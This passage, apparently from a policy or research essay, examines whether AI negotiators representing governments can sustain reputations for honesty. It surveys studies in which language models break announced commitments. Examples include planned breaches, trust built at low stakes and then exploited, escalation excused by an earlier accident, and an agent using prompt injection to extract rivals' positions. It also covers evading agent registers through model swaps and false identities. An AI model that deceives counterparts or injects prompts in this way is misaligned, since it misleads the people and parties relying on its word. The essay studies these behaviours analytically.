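A minister about to leave office can't sell the ministry's good name to a successor, so the prospect of a sale would not stop that minister from approving a false red line. It might restrain a company that supplies AI negotiators, because the company's name can outlast dozens of versions of its agents and adds to the price a buyer would pay for the company. However, the company's customers are the governments its agents represent, not the rivals who have to believe those agents. The company therefore gains from a reputation for honesty only if enough governments prefer an agent that rivals believe to one that lies on request.

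*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models a market in which customers cannot see when a firm changes hands. Firms trade names actively in this market, but there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Names are still informative in a later model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), where they become more valuable after a success and less valuable after a failure. If the upstream government can put a different AI model behind a trusted name without telling anyone, it has good reason to do so just before it plans to lie. The downstream ministry should therefore trust a name less than it would trust a version it knew to be unchanged.

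A visible change does not have to erase a record either. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) model firms whose customers can see when there is a new owner and may be tempted to leave. In equilibrium, customers believe that the new owner is good too, so the reputation survives the sale. The *h* in the replacement formula therefore depends on what rivals believe about successors as well as on how often ministries change models. If the upstream government is known to choose new models for their honesty, its rivals have reason to apply the old model's record to its successor.

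An opportunist's reputation for honesty can fade even if nobody ever wipes its record. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a long-lived player who is either an ordinary opportunist or a committed type that always acts in one way, such as honestly, whatever it stands to gain. Others see only noisy signs of what the player does. Cripps and colleagues prove that if the committed behaviour goes against an opportunist's immediate interests, an opportunist cannot keep up the reputation for ever, and others will almost surely learn that it is not the committed type.

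Suppose the downstream ministry sees a hint that the upstream government has shaded its limit, and an opportunist is twice as likely as an honest government to produce such a hint. If the ministry had thought there was a 50% chance that the government was honest, it lowers its estimate to 33%. If it had started at 99%, it lowers its estimate only to 98%. A government with an excellent record can therefore shade its limit slightly with almost no damage to its reputation. If it does this repeatedly, however, the hints add up until the ministry knows that the government is an opportunist.

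This erosion occurs because the ministry can't see every lie clearly. If it could, a single lie would expose the opportunist, and fear of exposure could sustain the reputation indefinitely. A reputation for honesty about reservoirs, which satellites can photograph, should therefore last longer than one for honesty about red lines.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs a way to renew doubt about the player, for instance by letting the player's type change from time to time. An occasional change of AI model might do this, giving the upstream government a reason to prove itself again. Similarly, Sartori finds that some chance of change makes states invest more in a reputation for resolve. But a wipe does much more than renew a little doubt, and in the river example honesty cannot survive if wipes happen more than once every 21 years.

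### Copies

A government can run a copy of its AI negotiator in every set of talks it holds. Because the copies run on the same weights and instructions, what one does is much stronger evidence about the rest than one ambassador's conduct is about others from the same ministry, who share some training but differ in character.

Suppose the downstream ministry thinks there is a 90% chance that the upstream version never lies, and a 10% chance that it lies half the time when a lie would help. The ministry then expects a lie in 5% of such cases. If it catches one copy lying, it knows that the version sometimes lies, so it now expects every other copy to lie in 50% of such cases. If it had instead caught one of ten ambassadors whose characters were unrelated, it would have learned nothing about the other nine.

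True statements also count in favor of every copy. If the ministry checks five statements made when a lie would have helped and finds them all true, the chance that the version is the lying kind drops from 10% to about 0.3%. The drop is the same whether one copy made all five statements or five copies made one each.

Inferring one agent's honesty from another's works only if the two are copies. A private order to lie in one set of talks would make that agent a different version, and the downstream ministry would not see the order. Even if the agents are exact copies, one may by chance lie while the other tells the truth, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same inputs (*AI Identity*, 2026).

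Copies can also increase the expected loss from a lie. Suppose the upstream government uses one version of the agent in ten sets of talks with ten neighbours, each worth as much to it as the river talks, and the neighbours share what they learn. A lie in one set of talks still gains 3, but if it is exposed, the government now loses its credibility in all ten, so the expected loss rises from 4.5 to 45. The government then has reason to stay honest even if the agent is replaced much more often, because the chance of a wipe can reach about 58% a year before lying becomes worthwhile.

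The government might instead lie in all ten talks at once and gain 30. If each lie has its own even chance of exposure, at least one will almost certainly come out, and the expected loss is about 90. But if all ten copies work from the same instructions, a single leak could expose every lie. With an even chance of that leak, the expected loss is 45, or one and a half times the gain. That ratio is the same as for one lie in one set of talks, so using copies has added no deterrence.

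These calculations assume that one government is responsible for all ten copies. If ten governments rent the same version from one supplier and rivals track reputation by version, a lie by the upstream government also damages the other nine. The upstream government still loses an expected 4.5 at most, or less if it can switch suppliers. The other nine lose up to 40.5 in total, but the upstream government has no reason to take that loss into account.

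Sharing a version also weakens honest governments' incentive to tell the truth. Suppose each of the other customers has a 1% yearly chance of being caught in a lie that ruins the version's record for everyone. A ruined record affects an honest government's incentives in the same way as a wiped one, because the government's own conduct no longer makes any difference. Five other customers are enough to raise the yearly chance of a ruined record above 4.8%. With nine, the expected loss from lying falls to about 2.3, and even a careful government has reason to tell a lie worth 3.

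Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains how shared blame can become self-sustaining. Outsiders see a member's past imperfectly, so they judge the member partly by the group's record. They could ignore that record if they saw individual conduct perfectly. Members have a reason to protect the group's name only if outsiders can see some of their individual conduct.

In Tirole's example, a temporary rise in the gains from corruption leaves a society corrupt for good. People who took bribes then have damaged their records, so they have less reason to stop. Because many of them are still around, outsiders suspect even newcomers. The newcomers would have to stay honest for years before anyone trusted them, so they turn to corruption too, which keeps the suspicion justified. A brief crackdown does not reverse the process. Tirole presents this as an example rather than a general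 law, but governments that use the same discredited version of an agent could get stuck in the same way.

A car manufacturer can protect its reputation by dismissing careless workers, because it knows who built each car even if the buyer doesn't. A supplier of AI negotiators could similarly stop serving any government that orders its agents to lie. But to find out which governments do this, it would have to read their instructions, which contain the negotiating limits that governments most want to keep secret.

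Copies can undermine probation too. If the downstream ministry measured probation in checked statements instead of years, the upstream government could run hundreds of copies through trivial talks and complete it within a week. A caught liar would lose almost nothing by starting again. Probation deters lying only through the losses it imposes, so the ministry should measure it in years or in benefits withheld.

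Copying an agent strengthens its reputation when one government answers for every copy, that government's rivals share what they learn about the copies, and lies are likely to be discovered independently of one another. Copying weakens the reputation when several governments use the same version and none of them can stop the others from lying, or when a disgraced agent's replacement can use copies to build a new record quickly.

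### False identities and agent registers

Copies are more dangerous when rivals don't know they are copies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns of swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents that let bad actors control markets, avoid reputation systems and commit fraud with plausible deniability. The upstream government can't pretend to be several governments at the negotiating table, but it could secretly run a water-data service, an environmental monitor and a few brokers, and have them all confirm a false reservoir level. The downstream ministry would then mistake one government's claim for several independent reports.

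A government could also attack the record of a rival's AI negotiator by filing invented complaints under false identities. As the earlier table showed, even a 5% rate of false accusations can be enough to make a lie that gains 3 worth telling.

A government could also run several agents openly and tell its small lies through the less important ones. If rivals keep a separate record for each agent, the government's best-known negotiator keeps its reputation for honesty until the government has the most to gain from a lie.

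Proposals for agent identifiers aim to prevent this by linking each agent to related agents and to the people responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such an identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the history of a particular plane. Each running instance would carry a code with one part for the system and another for the instance. If the underlying model changed, the system part would change too. A further-trained version would get a new code with a link to the original, and an instance that created other instances would be linked to them.

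Chan and colleagues describe several levels at which a register could collect incidents. For the river talks, the level chosen determines what a liar would have to do to escape the record.

| Record kept for | Lies it would bring together | How a liar could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Those told in one conversation | Start a new conversation |
| One version | Those told by every copy, whoever used it | Retrain or update the agent |
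| All versions of a system | Those told before and after each update | Switch to another supplier |
| The user, here the upstream government | Those told by any agent it has declared | Use an undeclared agent |

The last row would be the most useful for diplomacy, because a state can't easily become another state. Chan and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to name the user only when the stakes are high, as they surely would be in treaty talks. The other rows would still help the downstream ministry judge whether a lie came from a particular model or from the government behind it.

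The identifier also has to be usable outside the ministry that issues it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A downstream delegate could not use an upstream ministry's private serial number to look up an agent's past.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a stricter scheme for internet forums. A trusted intermediary would give each person only one permanent identifier for each community, encrypted so that not even the intermediary could tell whose was whose. Members could still join under ordinary names, but refusing the permanent one would make others suspicious. A river commission could adapt this by giving each state one identifier for its AI negotiators, which would pass from each version to the next. The commission wouldn't need the encryption,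 since everyone knows which states share the river.

By contrast, some registers for commercial agents let owners start again. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It includes registers of agents' identities, client feedback and outside checks. But anyone can create an identity, and the standard doesn't establish which person or company is behind it, so the owner of a disgraced agent can abandon its entry and create another.

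A register also depends on accurate, current information. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model. Users could break the link between an old instance and a new one by copying the old conversation into the new one by hand. Chan and colleagues base their scheme on companies that run AI systems for others, and they leave open how it would cover users who run their own, as a foreign ministry with secrets to protect might well do.

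Someone could also attach a genuine identifier to the wrong agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal identifiers, and *AI Identity* points out that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying its identity to particular hardware, because weights can be copied. A downstream delegate would therefore need proof that the registered version was the one in the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identifiers for agents would be effective or practical on a large scale.

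Even with a complete and accurate register, the downstream ministry would know only which version it was talking to and what that version and its predecessors had done. *AI Identity* notes that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do. To judge a new version with no record of its own, the ministry would have to rely on how similar systems have behaved when they could gain by lying.

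## Do AI negotiators keep their word when reputation is at stake?

In experiments published by mid-2026, language models often did not do what they had announced, even when the other players could see their whole record. The rate of broken announcements ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the game. The experiments provide less evidence about why models keep their word when they do. The reason matters because the threat of future distrust can deter only an agent or government that responds to it.

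### Three reasons for telling the truth

Suppose the upstream government's AI negotiator admits that it could release 40 cubic metres. It may have compared what it would gain by lying about its limit with what it would lose if the downstream ministry stopped trusting it. Or its training may have rewarded honesty in repeated dealings, so that it tells the truth from habit without making that comparison. Or it may follow a rule against lying, whatever the payoff.

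The delegate hears 40 in each case, so the only way to tell which agent is speaking is to change the situation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

| What changes | An agent that weighs the future | An agent with a trained habit | An agent with a fixed honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that this is the last round | Lies if a lie gains anything | Changes only if its training included last rounds | Stays honest |
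| Nobody else will see its record | Lies more | May not change | Stays honest |
| The prize for a lie grows | Lies once the prize exceeds the expected loss | Changes only as far as its training rewarded this | Stays honest |
| The setting is unlike anything in its training | Works out the payoffs afresh | Could go either way | Stays honest |

In a real language model the last two columns overlap, since any honesty rule it follows also came from its training or instructions. A running copy of the model stops when the talks end, so it has no future dealings to weigh when deciding whether to keep its word, unless something makes it count its government's later dealings as its own.

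### Programs that cheat late

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built agents that roughly fit these descriptions. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate before each move and may break any agreement. The agents negotiated through contracts about the next turn rather than in ordinary language. Each contract was either a mutual promise not to attack or an exact list of moves for both sides.

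Programs that always kept their contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as similar programs that could not communicate. Other programs agreed to a contract and then picked whichever move looked best for the coming turn, assuming that their partner would comply. When these programs played against the honest ones, they won two to three times as often.

Kramár and colleagues then let the honest programs respond. Some refused to deal with a cheat for the rest of the game. Others chose moves that improved their own chances of winning and reduced the cheat's, which worked better. When most players punished cheats this way, a cheat won less often than the punishers did.

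Finally, the researchers tuned a cheating program to play against six punishers. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers chose the thresholds for gain and weakness by trying many combinations, each in more than 40,000 games. The best version kept 99.8% of its promises not to attack. In the games where it broke one, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishers.

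This program never calculated the value of its reputation, but its designers had tuned its thresholds so that it acted as though it had. In a group that never punished anyone, the same thresholds would have made it keep many contracts it could have profitably broken. It also behaved much like the enemy in Sobel's model, who supplies accurate information until the stakes are high enough.

A record like that is hard to tell from honesty. Suppose the downstream ministry thinks it is equally likely to be facing this program or one that never breaks a contract. After the program keeps 100 contracts, the ministry should raise its estimate that the program is the honest one from 50% to only about 55%. If the breaches come late in the game, 100 early contracts are even weaker evidence of honesty.

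These were broken promises rather than lies, because the programs chose their moves only after agreeing to the contract and so had no plan to break it when they agreed. Punishing also put the punisher at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was not completely stable, since its members could gain by cheating a little or by leaving the punishment to others.

Meta's CICERO, also from 2022, played Diplomacy in ordinary language. It combined a language model with a planning program and reached human-level results. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites that research as showing both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. But Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, report that a later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy rather than communication. An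 AI diplomat's win rate is therefore a poor guide to whether its rivals believed it.

### Does a visible record change what models do?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models cooperate when strangers can see what they have done. Twelve agents running on the same model played 12 rounds of a donation game. In each round, a donor gave up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could benefit from giving only if later partners saw that it had been generous.

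Donors saw what their partner had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The better-scoring half of the agents then moved on to the next generation, where new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

Average resources rose over the generations when the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not when they ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. Average donations started at 50% or more in those three runs, and at 44% and 47% in the two that failed. When donors could see only one round back, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents, and Gemini's weak gains disappeared. How far back donors could see seems to have mattered, but not for every model. The agents made no statements to each other,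 so the game did not directly test lying.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four games where each player does better by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. The models were consistently selfish when they played a single round. They cooperated when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but cooperation fell drastically when partners changed. Trusted mediators and contracts with payments attached worked better than repetition or a visible record of past behavior.

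The same models were selfish in a single round and cooperative in a long game, which a fixed rule in favour of cooperating can't explain. One would expect this from agents that weigh the future, and most of the reasons the models gave appealed at least partly to self-interest. However, a model trained on many game theory textbooks might produce the same moves and reasons by imitation. The result about changing partners is encouraging for two states that share a river, since they can't change partners, but less so for a government that hopes a reputation earned with one neighbour will carry over to the next.

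A good reputation can also benefit AI agents. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, a 2026 study of repeated games, five language-model agents played Avalon, in which some players have secret roles that require them to deceive the others. The agents kept notes on each other from one game to the next, and those with high reputations got onto 46% more teams. But in their notes, they described the same agent as "straightforward" when it played a good role and "subtle" when it played an evil one. They were right to separate the two, because the game assigned roles at random, so a lie told in an evil role is weak evidence of how honest an agent is in general. Unlike Avalon players, who learn each other's roles when a game ends, a foreign ministry isn't shown what the other parties concealed when talks end.

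### Announcements over ten rounds

In the closest test of lying, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a group of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, then announced what it would do, then acted. The announcements were not binding. After each round, all the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and scored each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those scores went into the next round's planning.

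The private plan can be used to distinguish a lie from a change of mind. If an agent plans one action, announces another and then carries out the plan, it has made a false statement about its intentions. If its plan and announcement agree but its action differs, it has broken its word without planning to. The plan is still text that the model generated, and Shi and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

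They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 repetitions of each game for groups made up of a single model. No model was simply honest or dishonest:

- GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game where diners split a restaurant bill, but 15.3% in one where everyone's reward depends on the laziest member of the group.
- Claude kept every announcement in that second game and broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to bear a cost for the rest.
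- Llama broke 10.2% when the group shared a fishing lake and 98.6% when the players were choosing whether to go to a bar that is fun only if it is less than half full.

Where the models broke most of their announcements, they had usually stated in their private plans that they would. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned over 90% of their breaches. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5%.

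Some of the spread fits the theory of cheap talk. A player gains little by misleading the others when the reward depends on everyone making an effort, but may gain a lot by talking them out of going to a crowded bar. The rate of false announcements alone does not show whether anyone suffered, however. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then almost always ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they did so by ordering the expensive meal, and all did worse.

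The timing of the lies is harder to reconcile with a concern for reputation. An agent that cares about future rounds has the most to lose by lying in the first of ten, so it should lie late if at all, as the tuned cheat in Diplomacy did. Claude instead lied most at the start. In the restaurant game it broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In a game about paying into a shared fund, both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke 97% to 100% of announcements at the start and 10% or fewer towards the end. Claude's rate in that game was 8% in the last round, when a player that knew the game was ending would have had no reason to protect its reputation.

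This looks more like learning from experience than foresight. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents adapted after deception had led to bad results, but they say the change could also come from rules of thumb that depend on the prompt's wording. Not every model improved. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of the volunteering game and over 30% by the fifth, apparently after finding that others would volunteer.

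If AI negotiators become honest only after experience, they need to remember earlier talks. A negotiator with no record of them would always be in the position Claude was in during the first round of the restaurant game, when its announcements were worthless.

All the groups played ten rounds with full records, so the study can't show how the agents would have behaved in a shorter game or with hidden records. The nearest comparison is a companion paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models in single-round games and found that they broke their public promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did so without saying in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The experimenters assigned the promises in those games, whereas the agents in the ten-round games chose their own, so the difference between the two rates would not measure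 the effect of reputation.

Shi and colleagues also tested groups that mixed different models, in 108 further combinations of game, model and seating. Some models treated an announcement as a commitment, while others treated it as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Two states that buy their AI negotiators from different companies could have the same problem. If the upstream system says "we plan to release 40" as a non-binding statement and the downstream system treats it as a pledge, the downstream ministry will record any smaller release as a broken promise.

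### Promises on the Diplomacy board

Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues built software that describes the board in words, lets the models send each other private or public messages, and collects their orders. Each player keeps a private diary, rates every other player on a scale from enemy to ally, and sees past moves. A player who breaks a promise therefore faces the same six players next turn, and they can use these records to remember what it did.

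Duffy and colleagues tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read the model's messages and picked out the promise it was most confident about, and another judged whether the model kept that promise in its next set of orders. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises, at 35% on average, and Kimi K2 broke the most, at 51%.

| Type of promise | Broken, across the four models |
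|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack, or to defend | 19% to 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
| To support another player's units | 66% to 76% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood which promises would limit their options, and broken those while keeping the easy ones. Another possible explanation is that the models made mistakes. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct order, and the models often got these orders wrong. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of all orders, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Such mistakes alone are unlikely to explain rates above 60%, but these figures don't show how many of the broken promises were lies when the models made them.

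The judging was also rough. In a check of 50 messages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. There was also no comparison between players who remember and players who do not, so the figures show how often models break their word in a long game, but not whether the length of the game restrained them.

Talking may have restrained OpenAI's o3, judging by one result. When the players could not communicate, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, territory and speed of winning. When they could negotiate, its lead was only 0.65 points and not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take land from its allies. Another possibility is that Kimi K2 gained more than o3 from being able to talk.

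Reputation also depends on listeners doubting known liars, and the listeners in these games were not very careful. In a separate experiment, the researchers made every other power Turkey's enemy and told the model playing Turkey how to win them over. Lies and sincere-sounding apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. Every listener was a copy of Mistral Small, a fairly small model, so a ministry should expect a better system to be harder to fool.

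### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne ran the experiment that looks most like rivalry between states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games as leaders of nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual move. It chose both from the same list of 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. A model saw its rival's signals and moves from the last five turns. Serious betrayals involving nuclear weapons remained visible for longer, fading by about 15% a turn.

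| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Move was more aggressive than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Move was less aggressive than the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Rivals rated its recent signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Rivals rated its recent signals not credible | 8% | 9% | 21% |

The models' credibility ratings of one another followed their records. Rivals rated Claude and GPT-5.2 about equally credible, and both far more credible than Gemini, whose signals were right only half the time. The models could read a record well enough to punish an unreliable speaker, although they had some help, because their instructions included assessing the rival's credibility on every turn.

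The models were worse at noticing when a speaker was unreliable. Claude's moves matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60% did. Payne calls this a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later, and notes that opponents failed to adapt even though the records they saw showed the pattern. The downstream ministry could make the same mistake if it trusted the upstream system's red lines because its routine forecasts had been accurate.

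The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast. Each option has a hidden number, and a move counts as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. The conventional options sit close together, so a leader who announces artillery exchanges (60) and then launches all-out conventional war (100) still scores a match. The nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counts as a mismatch.

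These gaps may not be lies for other reasons too. A rival saw each signal only after making its own move for that turn, and it saw the actual move at the same time, so a false signal could shape its later expectations but could not mislead it about that move. Some gaps were also accidents. In 86% of the games, the simulation at least once replaced a nuclear-level move with a harsher one and told only the side that had made it. Like the downstream ministry with its leaked instructions, the rival could not tell a malfunction from a broken word, and the models sometimes took advantage of this. In one game, Claude reasoned that an earlier accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

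The most dramatic case also involved an accident. GPT-5.2 had spent much of one game announcing stronger actions than it took, and on turn 18 it threatened a nuclear strike but carried out only a conventional assault. Its opponent, Gemini, concluded that it was bluffing. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, but an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint. But GPT-5.2's signal on that turn was true. Gemini had learned to discount its threats, much as Sartori's theory would predict, and was caught off guard by a sincere one.

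### What happened when time ran out

Payne's games also come closest to testing how models behave in a last round. Nine of them had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns that the models knew about. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75% of them when there was one. With a deadline, the median of its most aggressive moves on the escalation scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning).

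In one game, two sides competed for minerals, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. Claude noted that GPT-5.2's signals had matched its moves perfectly for five turns and expected another conventional attack. GPT-5.2, which was behind, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Even an honest signal would have reached Claude too late, so this was not necessarily a lie. But it shows that five reliable turns were a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do on the last one.

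Claude and Gemini changed much less. Their moves were about as aggressive on average with a deadline as without one, so deadlines do not affect all models alike. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, the opponent was about to launch a first strike, and in another, defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the rest of the scenario. A clean test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and compare how often signals were false as well as how aggressive the moves were.

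Following through on threats brought little reward in these games. Claude made 34 explicit conditional threats and usually acted in line with them, while GPT-5.2 made 241 and often failed to back them up. Yet rivals de-escalated at nearly the same rate, after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Because credibility brought so little benefit, the risk of losing it could not have restrained the players much.

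Unlike governments in Sartori's theory, the models also never conceded a minor issue to protect their word. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. This may be partly because leaders were told in the scenarios that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. A river dispute in which only one year in four is vital would give a model more reason to concede.

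A foreign ministry should be cautious about applying any of the percentages to its own talks. There were only 21 games, the states were fictional, and the instructions gave each leader a personality. One leader's biography described him as cunning and unpredictable, so a model in that role may have been playing the part when it wrote about the uses of an unpredictable reputation. All three models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding most likely to apply to real talks is that a model's conduct can change sharply with the deadline and the stakes, because the other experiments also found large changes from one setting to the next.

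### Who has to feel the penalty

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MIT-led competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators built on language models. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The competition did not test reputation, because the agents had no memory of past encounters and the researchers measured deals, payoffs and impressions, not lies.

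The competition shows how agents treat each other when no future dealings are at stake. The agent that used prompt injection to extract its opponents' positions won the most value for itself, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. In a single encounter, those ratings hurt it only because the organisers counted them in the overall ranking. This scoring rule partly replaced the penalty that a bad reputation would bring in repeated talks. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that friendliness might bring better, or at least different, results if agents could remember each other.

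Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o mini, so their differences came from the instructions people wrote. Duffy and colleagues saw a similar effect in Diplomacy, where instructions that urged attack cut the share of Mistral Small's units that stayed put from 59% to 24%. In Anthropic's staff market, by contrast, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices. The effect of instructions evidently depends on the model and the task, but a ministry will often be able to make its agent more ruthless by instructing it to be.

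Reputation penalties may not deter the AI agent itself. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs such penalties for AI agents in online marketplaces, notes that the usual theory assumes a seller who always makes the best response to the rules. A language model reacts to the wording of its prompt, so a penalty that would deter a perfectly rational cheat may not change the model's behavior. If the downstream ministry threatened 11 years of distrust, an AI negotiator whose instructions never mention the threat might still state the same false red line. The officials who write those instructions can respond to the threat, as long as they expect to bear some of the consequences.

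An experiment on this would need a player to act as the ministry, writing the agents' instructions and keeping the winnings. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) already has some of the other parts. Its agents, which run on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, play a sustainability game in which the experimenters can separately permit them to lie and show them how truthful their neighbours have been. Adding the ministry player, and varying only whether it has further rounds to come, would show whether the prospect of distrust changes what the ministry asks for, what the agent says, or neither.

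## Could a binding commitment to honesty do the work of reputation?

Reputation deters a lie only if the liar has enough to lose in later dealings. An honesty commitment is an arrangement made before talks that is meant to prevent an agent from lying in them. It would not depend on later dealings. If the upstream government sent an AI negotiator that could not lie, and the downstream delegate knew this, the delegate could believe a red line at 30 even if the two states never met again.

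### Agents who cannot give way

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of binding oneself through an agent in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, then going over the limit would cost the buyer more than the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer makes the claim true because, as Schelling argues, a true claim is easier to prove than a false one.

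The buyer can get the same result by sending an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Schelling gives the example of American officials negotiating under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. The method works only if the instructions are very hard to change and the other side can see that.

A ministry could lock an AI negotiator's instructions in this way and include a ban on lying. But it could probably also lock the agent to a position, which is how Schelling's agents bind their principals. The upstream government, whose true limit is 40, could lock its agent into walking away from any figure above 30. "Our red line is 30" would then be true, so an honesty rule would allow it, and the delegate would lose the same 10 cubic metres as before. The lock is also more dangerous than the bluff. If the downstream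 government has locked its own agent at 35, the talks collapse, even though both governments would have accepted 35.

Schelling adds that the seller might pay the third party to cancel the bet, in which case the bargaining has only shifted to those two. A lock has the same weakness if the upstream ministry holds the key. With an honesty commitment, the main danger is that the ministry will unlock it on its own initiative, just when a lie is worth most.

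In Chlaß and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), players could commit themselves before an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept or reject it. Responders exploited their commitments, but less than theory predicts.

### Who gains when one side cannot lie?

Suppose states A and B have to divide 10 units of something, and B makes one final offer that A can accept or answer with war. B expects 2 from a war, after the costs of fighting. A expects 6 if it is strong and 2 if it is weak. There is a 30% chance that A is strong, and only A knows whether it is. A accepts any offer at least as good as war.

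If B cannot believe anything A says, for the reasons Fearon gave, it has two sensible offers:

- Offering 6 satisfies A either way and leaves B with 4.
- Offering 2 satisfies only a weak A. B gets 8 with a 70% chance and 2 from a war with a 30% chance, or 6.2 on average.

So B offers 2, and war follows 30% of the time. A gets 6 when it is strong and 2 when it is weak, an average of 3.2.

Suppose A's agent has to state A's value truthfully, and B knows this. B offers 6 to a strong A and 2 to a weak one, and they never fight. B's average rises to 6.8. A's average is still 3.2, because B always offers exactly what A would get by fighting. Each war between B and a strong A would have destroyed 2 units, so honesty saves 0.6 on average, and B gets all of it.

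A has no reason to volunteer for this commitment, and does better without it if it costs anything to set up or exposes any other secret. But B could pay A to adopt it, and any payment between A's costs and 0.6 would leave both better off. With a payment of 0.3 and no other costs, A would expect 3.5 and B 6.5.

If the two states take turns holding the secret, they may not need a payment, because each would average 5 a round if both were bound to honesty, compared with 4.7 if neither was. Rival states that share a river might well be in this position, since each knows things about its own dams and harvests that the other does not.

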